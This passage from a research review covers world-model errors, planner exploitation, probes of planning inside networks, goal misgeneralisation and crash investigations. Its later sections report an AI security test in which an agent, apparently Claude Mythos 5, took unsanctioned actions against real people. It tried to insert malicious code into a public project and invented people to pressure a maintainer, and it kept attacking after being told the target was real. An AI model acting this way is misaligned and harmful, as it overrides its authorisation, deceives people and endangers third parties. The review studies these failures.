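*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its formal account on rankings too. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ when $T$ gives the true transition probabilities, and let $\hat{T}$ be the agent's model of them. The pair $T$, $\hat{T}$ is *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi)$$

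The corner contains such a reversal. With repeated readings, waiting is worth 0 and looking twice and then going is worth −1.28, but the robot's model assigns them 0 and 0.45, so it ranks looking twice and going above waiting. A model that overrated every policy by the same amount, however large, would not be exploitable, because it would still rank the policies correctly.

The main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent sees the state and discounts later rewards. It has three further conditions:

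- Under each model, some policies are worth more than others.
- The two models do not rank all the policies identically.
- The agent's options include some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all policies sufficiently close to it.

Under these conditions, the two models always reverse the order of some pair of policies.

The proof has two cases. If some change to a policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other, then small steps in that direction and the opposite one give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in the region, the two values always rise and fall together there. Because each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, they must then rise and fall together everywhere, so the models rank all policies identically, which the conditions exclude. The theorem still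 holds if the agent considers only policies within a fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

This result is weaker than the title suggests. The theorem shows only that two models that rank policies differently must differ over more than ties, so they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. That reversal may be tiny, and it may involve policies that no planner would choose. The policy that ranks highest under the wrong model can still be the best one in reality.

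A second theorem deals with size. It calls a pair of models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they reverse two policies and each model sees a gap of more than $\varepsilon$ between them. Let $\delta$ be the most by which the models can differ in the probability that an action leads to any given set of states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No reversal of that size exists as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

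$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the largest reward available in a single step, this gives:

| Largest error in the model ($\delta$) | Longest safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 steps |
| 1% | 11 steps |
| 0.1% | 33 steps |
| 0.01% | 101 steps |

To plan about ten times as far, an agent needs a model about a hundred times as accurate. This limit is exact in the worst case, which the paper illustrates with a simple environment. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a state where it receives no reward forever. One action is safe, and the other causes the fall with probability $\delta$, but the agent's model swaps the two actions. With an error of 1% and an effective horizon of 100 steps, the agent keeps choosing the risky action and expects a total reward of 100, but gets 50.3.

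Most errors are less precisely placed than this one, so a planner may do well far beyond the safe horizon. The theorems also don't cover hidden state, which the paper leaves to future work.

### Planning less far when data are scarce

The idea that a planner should look less far ahead when its model is poor is older. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build on a 2015 result by Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis. An agent estimates transition probabilities from $n$ samples of each action in each state. Designers will judge it with discount factor $\gamma$, but it plans with a smaller one, $\gamma'$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the resulting plan falls short of the best possible by at most

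$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma'}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma')^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{p}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the bound fails and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal under some transition model.

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it grows as $\gamma'$ shrinks. The second term comes from errors in the model, and it shrinks with more data or a smaller $\gamma'$. A smaller $\gamma'$ reduces it partly because errors build up over fewer steps. Lowering $\gamma'$ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the factor in front of the square root from 20,000 to 200. A short-sighted planner also has fewer policies to choose from, so it is less likely to pick one that fits the noise in its data. At $\gamma' = 0$, only the immediate reward counts and a single policy remains. In random environments with ten states and two actions, Arumugam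 and colleagues estimate that the number of policies rises to about 20 at $\gamma' = 0.99$.

The bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. In the same environments, it predicts that an intermediate horizon is best only for a narrow range of sample sizes. The effect is much clearer in the simulations, where agents that learned from 5 to 50 short runs did best with intermediate values of $\gamma'$, and the best value rose as the data increased.

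Arumugam and colleagues use the term *planner overfitting* for a planner that fits the errors in its model, much as a statistical model can fit the noise in its data. Limiting the size of the policy network is one way to reduce it. In one experiment, they trained policies of different sizes inside a learned model of Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. Larger networks kept scoring better in the model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they scored worse in the actual game.

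### Planners that exploit their models, and planners that may not

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which neural networks learned to predict the movements of five simulated systems, and a planner searched for good actions in each learned model. For a humanoid body, the planner found actions that made the humanoid float in midair in the learned model, which the real simulator does not allow, and the task failed. In a task where the agent has to catch a ball on a string in a cup, some plans sent the ball through the top of the cup, but the agent still learned to catch it. On this and the three other systems, the planner did almost as well as one that used the true simulator.

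Better predictions did not reliably lead to better plans. Lutter and colleagues trained some networks on sequences of predictions, each starting from the one before. Longer sequences kept reducing the average prediction error, but on two systems the planner's reward fell when the sequences became very long. Training on 3 to 5 steps worked best, although the planner looked more than 50 steps ahead. The average counts errors on all recorded movements, while a planner depends on the model's accuracy for the movements it is considering. (The drawer scorer that ranked recorded movements well and the planner's proposals badly had the same trouble.)

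Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested directly whether planners exploit their model's errors. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, using a world model learned entirely from recorded runs. Two of the planners sampled many action sequences. A third started from a small sampled plan and improved it with gradients, which measure how slightly changing each action would alter the predicted result. Gradients might lead a planner straight to the model's errors, so Younger compared each planner's predicted return with the return the robot then received.

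Every planner was too optimistic, predicting more reward than it earned. The gap was 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 with a horizon of 30. Reaching a goal earns a bonus of 1, so the gap is worth about two goals. The planner that improved a sampled plan was no more optimistic than the samplers, to within 0.05. A version that used gradients without a sampled start was the most optimistic at the longer horizons, and much less safe.

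Much of this optimism probably comes from the value network, which estimates the return beyond the horizon. Younger trained it to reflect the better actions in the data instead of the average ones, so some optimism is expected whatever the planner does. The optimiser's curse would add to the gap for the winning plan, but Younger's comparison can't isolate that effect because every planner in it is an optimiser. A test for exploitation would also need to measure the gap for plans that weren't selected for a high score.

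The measurement also leaves out prediction errors just before the robot hit something, when they would matter most. It uses only steps at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, and an episode ends at the first violation.

Spieler and Behnke (2026) report a more favourable result in *Dream-MPC*. Their planner takes a few action sequences from a trained policy, improves each with gradients, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again. On Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, predicted returns were quite close to actual returns. They tested for model exploitation only on this task and acknowledge that models of other environments may be less accurate.

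### Why the results differ

Spieler and Behnke credit the short horizon and the constant replanning. Replanning helps because each new observation corrects the starting point, so prediction errors can grow for only a few steps. This works only if the observation reveals the error in time. The corner robot also replans after every reading, but each reading has the same fault as the one before.

The effect of the planning horizon depends mostly on how far ahead the model learned to predict. In other tests, Spieler and Behnke found that lengthening a trained agent's horizon could lower its score, and they suspect that the model was inaccurate beyond the horizon used in training. In Younger's tests, every planner committed fewer violations at longer horizons, but Younger trained a separate model for each horizon, using recorded sequences of the same length. The increase in optimism from 10 steps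 to 30 may therefore come from the models as much as from the planning.

The training data differ too. The pendulum agent gathered its own experience while it learned, so if it acted on a false prediction, the result entered its data and could correct the model. Younger's robot had only the recorded runs, so nothing it did could correct a false prediction about an action missing from them.

The amount of search is another likely factor, though neither study isolates it. Spieler and Behnke's planner queries its model 75 times per step on the pendulum, compared with 120,000 for an older sampling planner. A planner that examines so few possibilities, all close to what a trained policy would do, is unlikely to come across a floating humanoid. However, Younger's samplers did not get consistently lower returns when given 128 times as many sequences.

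Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in a single environment. Together, the experiments show that severe exploitation happens but is not inevitable, and that a planner can be far too optimistic without being badly misled.

### Remedies for model error

A common precaution is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, and compare their predictions. Averaging over the ensemble makes a plan less likely to be chosen because of one model's mistake. In Lutter and colleagues' experiments with deterministic networks, it doubled the reward on the ball-and-cup task and raised it by up to 20% on other tasks, but even ensembles did not yield a usable model of the humanoid. An ensemble also doesn't expose a mistake that all its members share. If ten copies of the corner robot all assumed independent readings, they would all calculate a risk of 0.31%.

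A pessimistic planner penalizes plans on which its models disagree. Spieler and Behnke got mixed results with this penalty. Removing it from their own planner slightly lowered the score on three of four tasks and raised it on the fourth. When they added it to an existing planner, TD-MPC2, the average score on eight humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166. Almost all of that drop came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. On the other seven tasks, the average fell from 150 to 133.

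These penalties depend on good estimates of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues cite work in which such estimates were unreliable enough to harm performance. They add that estimates that are right on average may still be wrong for the plans a planner selects. Too much pessimism can also keep an agent from acting. For example, the corner robot would never go if it always assumed the worst about repeated readings.

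Keeping plans close to the recorded data avoids many bad predictions, since a model is usually most reliable where it has the most training data. Younger's value network learns only from actions that appear in the data, and Spieler and Behnke's planner starts from a trained policy. But an agent limited in this way misses good plans that nobody has tried. Closeness to the data is also hard to judge when the state is incomplete. For example, a trip past a pillar with someone hidden behind it looks the same as a hundred recorded trips when nobody was there.

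Safety filters block plans that look dangerous without changing the model. In Younger's system, a network predicts the distance to the nearest hazard, and a plan passes only if the predicted distance beyond a safety margin shrinks by no more than 5% per step. This test worked well as a warning signal. With margins of at least 0.1 metres, a violation followed about one in 2,000 plans that passed and about one in 30 that failed.

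The robot still hit something in 21% of episodes in the main comparison. Most of these violations happened when it carried out a plan that had failed the test, because it had no fallback such as stopping. Widening the margin reduced violations on the simpler course, but not consistently on a more crowded one. On the simpler course, widening it from zero to 0.5 metres cut violations from 57% to 7%, while the average return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 metres. On the crowded course, violations fell from 37% to 13% and then rose to 43%, as the robot more often found no plan that passed.

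Younger's filter also requires the distance to the nearest hazard to be measurable from the current observation, so these experiments do not test it on hidden hazards. A filter that uses the same incomplete state as the planner will miss the same hazards. At the blind corner, the robot needs a reading that doesn't share the error caused by the pillar. If it gets a second clear reading from the other side of the corridor, and the two readings have independent errors, the risk actually falls to 0.31%, and going is worth 0.69.

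## Tests of whether trained networks and language models track state and plan

Most of the planners in the experiments on flawed rewards and wrong models searched because engineers had written a search procedure for them. Most neural networks and language models are built without one, so researchers have to test whether these systems track hidden state or compare possible futures.

Behavioural tests change the task and observe how the system responds. If an agent finds a new route to its goal when the usual one is blocked, it is unlikely to be following a fixed list of moves. Failures are harder to interpret, because an agent that walks into a dead end may have no goal, or a goal and a wrong map. Success under familiar conditions is also weak evidence of planning, because the agent may be using a lookup table, as at the blind corner.

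The other method is to examine the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. Researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict something of interest, such as where the agent will go next. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, and a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. Altering the activations is a stronger test. If researchers change them so that the probe predicts "left" instead of "right", and the agent then goes left, its behaviour probably depends on that representation. They also need to try random changes of similar size, since any large disturbance may affect behaviour.

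### A plan inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without an explicit world model. The network carries internal state between moves and does three rounds of computation before each move. The whole board is visible, so the experiment tests lookahead rather than tracking of hidden state.

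For every square, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. Probes that used the network's activations did far better than probes that used the board. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded directions predicted its later actions more accurately.

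They then built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers altered its activations to mean "never" along the short route, and added an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Layer altered | Agent's own route, probe-based change | Agent's own route, random change | Box's route, probe-based change | Box's route, random change |
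|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers removed the arrow once the agent had passed it, so the network had to work out the rest of the long route itself. The success rate of the random changes varied so much that some must have worked quite often, but the probe-based changes were much more reliable.

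The evidence that the network evaluates its plans, rather than just storing them, is less systematic. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the decoded plan first runs into an obstacle and then changes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found a mechanism that could explain these changes in a network of the same design. That network stores its planned moves in 59 identifiable channels. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels.

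The weights connecting these channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. They extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative value that travels back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can take over. Knowing this, the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which enabled the network, trained on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level.

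The theorems on recoverable world models don't show whether an agent uses the model that can be recovered from its choices. This network does use one, at least in part, but its layers have the same grid layout as the board, which makes it easy to represent a plan square by square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

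### State and plans inside language models

A language model trained on the moves of the board game Othello has to infer the board, because it reads only the list of moves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Li, Hopkins and colleagues in which such a model developed a representation of the board that affected its output. The model was tracking state that its input doesn't show, but this is an easy case because the moves determine the board completely, so the model never needs to spread its belief over several possibilities. The paper also cites other work, including 2025 studies by Lindsey and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, which found that language models select later parts of their output before producing the parts in between.

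Arghal and colleagues studied whether a language model pursues a goal sensibly given its beliefs. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. They used 300 grids, with sides of 7 to 15 squares and anything from no walls to a full maze, and ran the model ten times on each. The share of moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on familiar layouts.

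The model also handled intermediate goals, succeeding every time it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

A probe of the model's activations recovered about three quarters of the map before the model began to reason, and about 60% afterwards. Its best guess for the position of the agent or goal was off by less than two squares on average. A linear probe recovered 39% on grids where a more powerful one recovered 76%, so the more powerful probe may be computing part of the map itself instead of reading it from the activations.

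On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid instead of a missing goal. This is plausible, but the 57.9% probably overstates the evidence for it, because with only four directions, some wrong moves will be optimal on a slightly wrong map by chance. The real map also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, with about 87% of moves optimal on it.

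They also looked for plans. Before the model reasoned, a probe could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After the model reasoned, the probe could predict the next single move in 66.5% of cases. Random guessing is a weak baseline for five moves, however, because paths across a grid often run straight for several squares, so a probe that repeated one direction would probably beat it too.

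Attempts to alter the model's beliefs mostly failed. Editing the activations to move the agent or the goal changed the model's choices only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs the action. Doing this where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid. The evidence for an internal map that guides the model's actions is therefore much weaker than in Sokoban.

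### Mazes with something hidden

Arghal and colleagues had also planned to hide parts of the grid, but they left partial observability to future work. In the setup they tried, the model could see three squares around itself, and squares it had already seen stayed visible. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. In their reasoning, the models focused on the next step and rarely considered their past actions. Forgetting the map can't fully explain these failures, since the explored squares remained visible.

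Newer models do better, but still not well. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, tested models on small mazes whose layout they never see. A model learns only the result of each move, such as being blocked by a wall. Some mazes have rivers that carry the player in an unknown direction and pits that lead to other pits, so the player can lose track of its position. On 5 × 4 mazes with both rivers and pits, and a limit of 200 steps, random walking succeeded in 3.2% of runs, GPT-5.5 in about 30%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 40%.

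When the models could write notes to themselves before each move, these figures rose to 60% and 70%. Potapov concludes that when models read only the plain history, they don't internally construct the information they would put in notes. But writing notes also gives a model more computation per move, which could help by itself. The figures also come from only a few runs. If there were ten per condition, a rise from three successes to six could easily be luck.

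The latest models have taken a related test in which the maze is visible but its rules are not. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), models see pictures of a maze containing keys, doors, switches and gates, and have to discover by experiment what each object does. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together succeeded in 18 of 100 attempts, compared with 6 of 150 for three other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The first two models solved none of the 35 mazes that contained a switch and a gate, so all 18 successes came from their 30 attempts at the other 15 mazes.

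The other three models stood on a working switch in 38 of 105 attempts but flipped one only twice. The paper attributes this to the models not discovering what switches do, since they had some success with keys, whose colour matches their doors. A preliminary experiment on other mazes complicates that explanation, because telling the models how every mechanism works did not increase the number they solved. The main test was also deliberately hard. It used pictures without text, and in the preliminary experiment, removing a text description of the current state cut the number of solved mazes from 27 to 5 out of 45.

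These results don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do in a maze with a hidden layout, or that language models track state badly in general. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to mazes.

### Keeping the belief state outside the model

A designer can also have an ordinary program track the hidden state. In the tiger problem, an agent that hears the tiger on the left, the left and then the right should believe there is an 85% chance that it is on the left, and so should an agent that hears it on the right, the left and then the left. A language model may still act differently after reading these two histories, because the texts differ. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, prevent this by calculating the probabilities with Bayes' rule and showing the language model only the result. They prove that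 the combined system chooses actions from the belief state alone. The best policy is therefore available to the system, but the language model may not find it.

The engine reportedly improved the agent's reward, the accuracy of its probabilities and the consistency of its decisions on the tiger problem and a simulated cyberattack. As with any belief state, the accuracy of the probabilities depends on how accurate the environment model is.

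*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model writes the environment model. The language model is given ten recorded runs, a description of the task and a list of the state variables, but not their hidden values. It proposes a program that models how the state changes and what the agent observes, and a filter checks how well the program explains the recorded observations. The language model revises the program, and a conventional planner then uses it to choose actions.

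On grid worlds, block stacking and Minesweeper, this method matched one that had access to the hidden states after each run. It was competitive with standard reinforcement learning agents trained on 330 times as many episodes. Results got worse when the researchers withheld meaningful information about the environment, so the method depends heavily on what the language model already knows about such tasks. People can read the program and inspect the belief at every step, which helps with safety and can't easily be done with activations.

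### A plan that succeeded only in imagination

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a single model that proposes a move, generates a picture of the result, and uses the picture to choose the next move. The researchers trained it on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes and tested it on puzzles with four, showing it the real board only after every fifth move. It solved 40% of them. A version trained to output moves without pictures solved 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 20% without special training.

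Because the agent's predictions are images, the researchers could replace them with others. With blank images, the agent solved 1% of the four-box Sokoban puzzles, so it clearly relies on its predictions. With images of the true results, it solved 43%, hardly more than with its own predictions, which suggests that most of its failures in Sokoban came from choosing bad moves. In Pacman, true images raised its success rate from 37% to 81%, so wrong predictions were a much larger problem there.

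Another version generates a complete plan, predicts whether it will work, and may compare it with a second plan. In one puzzle with three boxes, the agent wrote that its plan would put every box on a target in nine moves, but the plan failed when the agent carried it out.

The agent made this mistake often. On a set of three-box puzzles with traps, before reinforcement learning, the agent judged that 32% of its first plans would fail when it compared two plans. In fact 61% failed, so it must have wrongly approved at least 29% of them. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, it imagined a second plan only when it had rejected the first, and at least 95% of the plans it rejected were bad. Its approvals were less reliable. Across four sets of hard puzzles, it considered a second plan in 31% of episodes and succeeded in 41%, so it must have failed after settling for its first plan in at least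 28%. An overseer who relied on the agent's own assessment would approve many plans that don't work, even though the agent has no reason to mislead anyone.

### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also fail through *goal misgeneralisation*, in which it stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal it learned in training. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward may be exactly right, and the agent scores badly on it once conditions change.

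The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right.

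In another of their games, an agent earned reward by opening chests, which required keys. An agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them where they were plentiful, even though half were useless. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to a key with no door looks similar, and Arghal and colleagues suggest that it comes from an association between keys and progress in the model's training data.

To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One averages over possible goals $R$, and the other over possible fixed policies, or "devices", $d$:

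$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or device. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and the first explanation fits better. In a small grid, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 6.7% for one that got stuck after starting somewhere new. The sums quickly become impractical to compute in larger environments, and the answer depends on which goals the researcher thinks to include.

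More varied training often prevents the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Both remedies require the designer to know which proxy the agent might learn in place of the intended goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the failure can persist through ordinary training if situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. Suppose the coin is worth 10 and lies away from the end in one level in a thousand. An agent that always misses it there loses only 0.01 per level on average, which imperfect training may never correct. The paper proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, since ignoring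 the coin in those levels loses the full 10. This works only if the training procedure can produce such levels.

Later training doesn't necessarily erase an earlier goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. The agent's choices were fairly consistent, since a single score per object predicted its choice in 90% of pairs left out of the fitting. Features of the first target kept some of their value after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent learned less about what was new in the second, so reversing the order of training could change its final preferences.

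It is hard to predict which feature an agent will adopt. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than on colour. But a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line relied more on colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, but only for these small mazes.

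### Whether goal misgeneralisation needs lookahead

The CoinRun agent probably did not need to look ahead. Its network maps pictures of the game to an action, and a rule such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" would explain its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralisation can occur in a model that has not learned to optimise anything internally. Its feedforward network could still, in principle, do some lookahead within a single pass.

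One of their experiments gives more direct evidence. Training produces a policy and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. The researchers then made that wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. If the agent had chosen its moves by comparing the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or turned back. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies, and the policy was not using the critic to plan.

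The coin is in plain view, so the failure doesn't require hidden state in the game either. Nothing in training indicated which of two visible features the reward depended on. An overseer couldn't have inferred the agent's goal from its training performance, because the agent would have performed perfectly by pursuing either feature.

Lookahead would matter if something blocked the way right. An agent with a fixed habit of running right would get stuck, while a planner with the same wrong goal would look for a way round. Moving the coin shows which goal the agent pursues, so a designer can learn more by also blocking the familiar route to test how resourcefully the agent pursues that goal.

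## Reported incidents with driving systems and language-model agents

A case report can show that a failure happens outside experiments like CoinRun, where the researchers decided where to put the coin. It usually can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody has counted the similar occasions that ended well. The internal cause is also hard to establish from one event, unless the system logged its intermediate results or investigators can rerun it with something changed. Two road accidents are unusually informative about internal causes because the driving software had separate parts for detecting, tracking, predicting and braking, and investigators could examine the output of each.

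### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. That was roughly four times the distance it needed for a hard stop. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from how objects of that type usually move. Each time it changed the type, it discarded the previous positions and started again.

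| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary, out of the car's way |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, out of the car's way |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's way |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. A few of her earlier positions would have shown this, but the software either had no record of them or assumed that the object was following its lane. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

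The software planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then delayed emergency braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact would not have prevented the collision, since the car needed about 27 metres to stop and had about 23, but it could have cut the speed at impact to below 20 miles per hour.

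The Board concluded that the probable cause was the human operator looking at a phone instead of the road, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The lost history was therefore one cause among several. Uber revised the tracking and prediction software, removed the one-second delay and left the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on. In Uber's own simulation of the accident, the new software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

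### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise's lawyers had hired, explained the mistake in a technical report published in January 2024. The woman's legs were visible to one of the side cameras throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. It had also lost her correct position just before the impact, so it registered the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the road by pulling over after a minor side collision, but to stay where it was after a frontal collision with a person.

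The car's internal state lacked necessary evidence that was present in its observations. Given that state, pulling over was a reasonable response, and the car didn't need to plan far ahead to choose it. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have realised some kind of impact had happened and would not have driven on without checking. Checking corresponds to taking another reading in the blind-corner example, and the Cruise car's rule for side collisions did not include that option.

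California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay put after a similar collision. It estimated that without the change, such a collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide because Cruise had only one known case to base it on. Cruise's first written report to the federal safety regulator had left out the dragging, so anyone counting failures from such reports would have missed the worst part of this one.

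### A cybersecurity test in July 2026

Language-model agents have no separate tracker for investigators to inspect. Investigators can read the text an agent produces, including the reasoning it writes before acting, but that text may not reflect what determined the action.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave them open internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

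In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and describes the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". The 21% comes from one difficult task with the usual protections off, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

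The hidden fact in this case was whether the maintainer was a real person or a character in the exercise. Because the task was long, Mythos 5 periodically replaced its full record with a written summary, which served as its internal state. The summary called real people "personas". The agent appeared to have simply made a mistake, as the Cruise car had, and then acted sensibly on it, but AISI said in August that it could not yet be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

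### Telling the agent that the target was real

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the mistaken-belief explanation by editing that summary. They replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that an attack would affect real people. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions.

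With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The attacks did not decrease. With all 16 clarifications, the agent continued in all 25 runs. (A sample of that size is still compatible with a true rate as low as 89%.)

Adding a section that told the agent not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25. The clarifications had already stated that the maintainer was real and out of scope, but Mythos 5 did not act on those facts. The new section mainly added a direct order, which Mythos 5 usually followed.

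If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. The agent would also have needed to be very confident in that belief to justify them. With the blind corner's values, 1 for a simulated target and −100 for a real person, the agent should act only if the chance that the target is real is below 1 in 101. In one run, Mythos 5 noted that another user involved was real while reasoning that the situation was "presumably staged", which, even if sincere, expresses far less confidence than the agent would need.

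The experiment does not entirely rule out belief. Mythos 5 may have distrusted its own notes, and a direct question may prompt it to consider things it ignores while working. In a separate incident that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real systems after being wrongly told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Again, making it clearer that the systems were real had no meaningful effect on its actions, but it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

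### Other explanations

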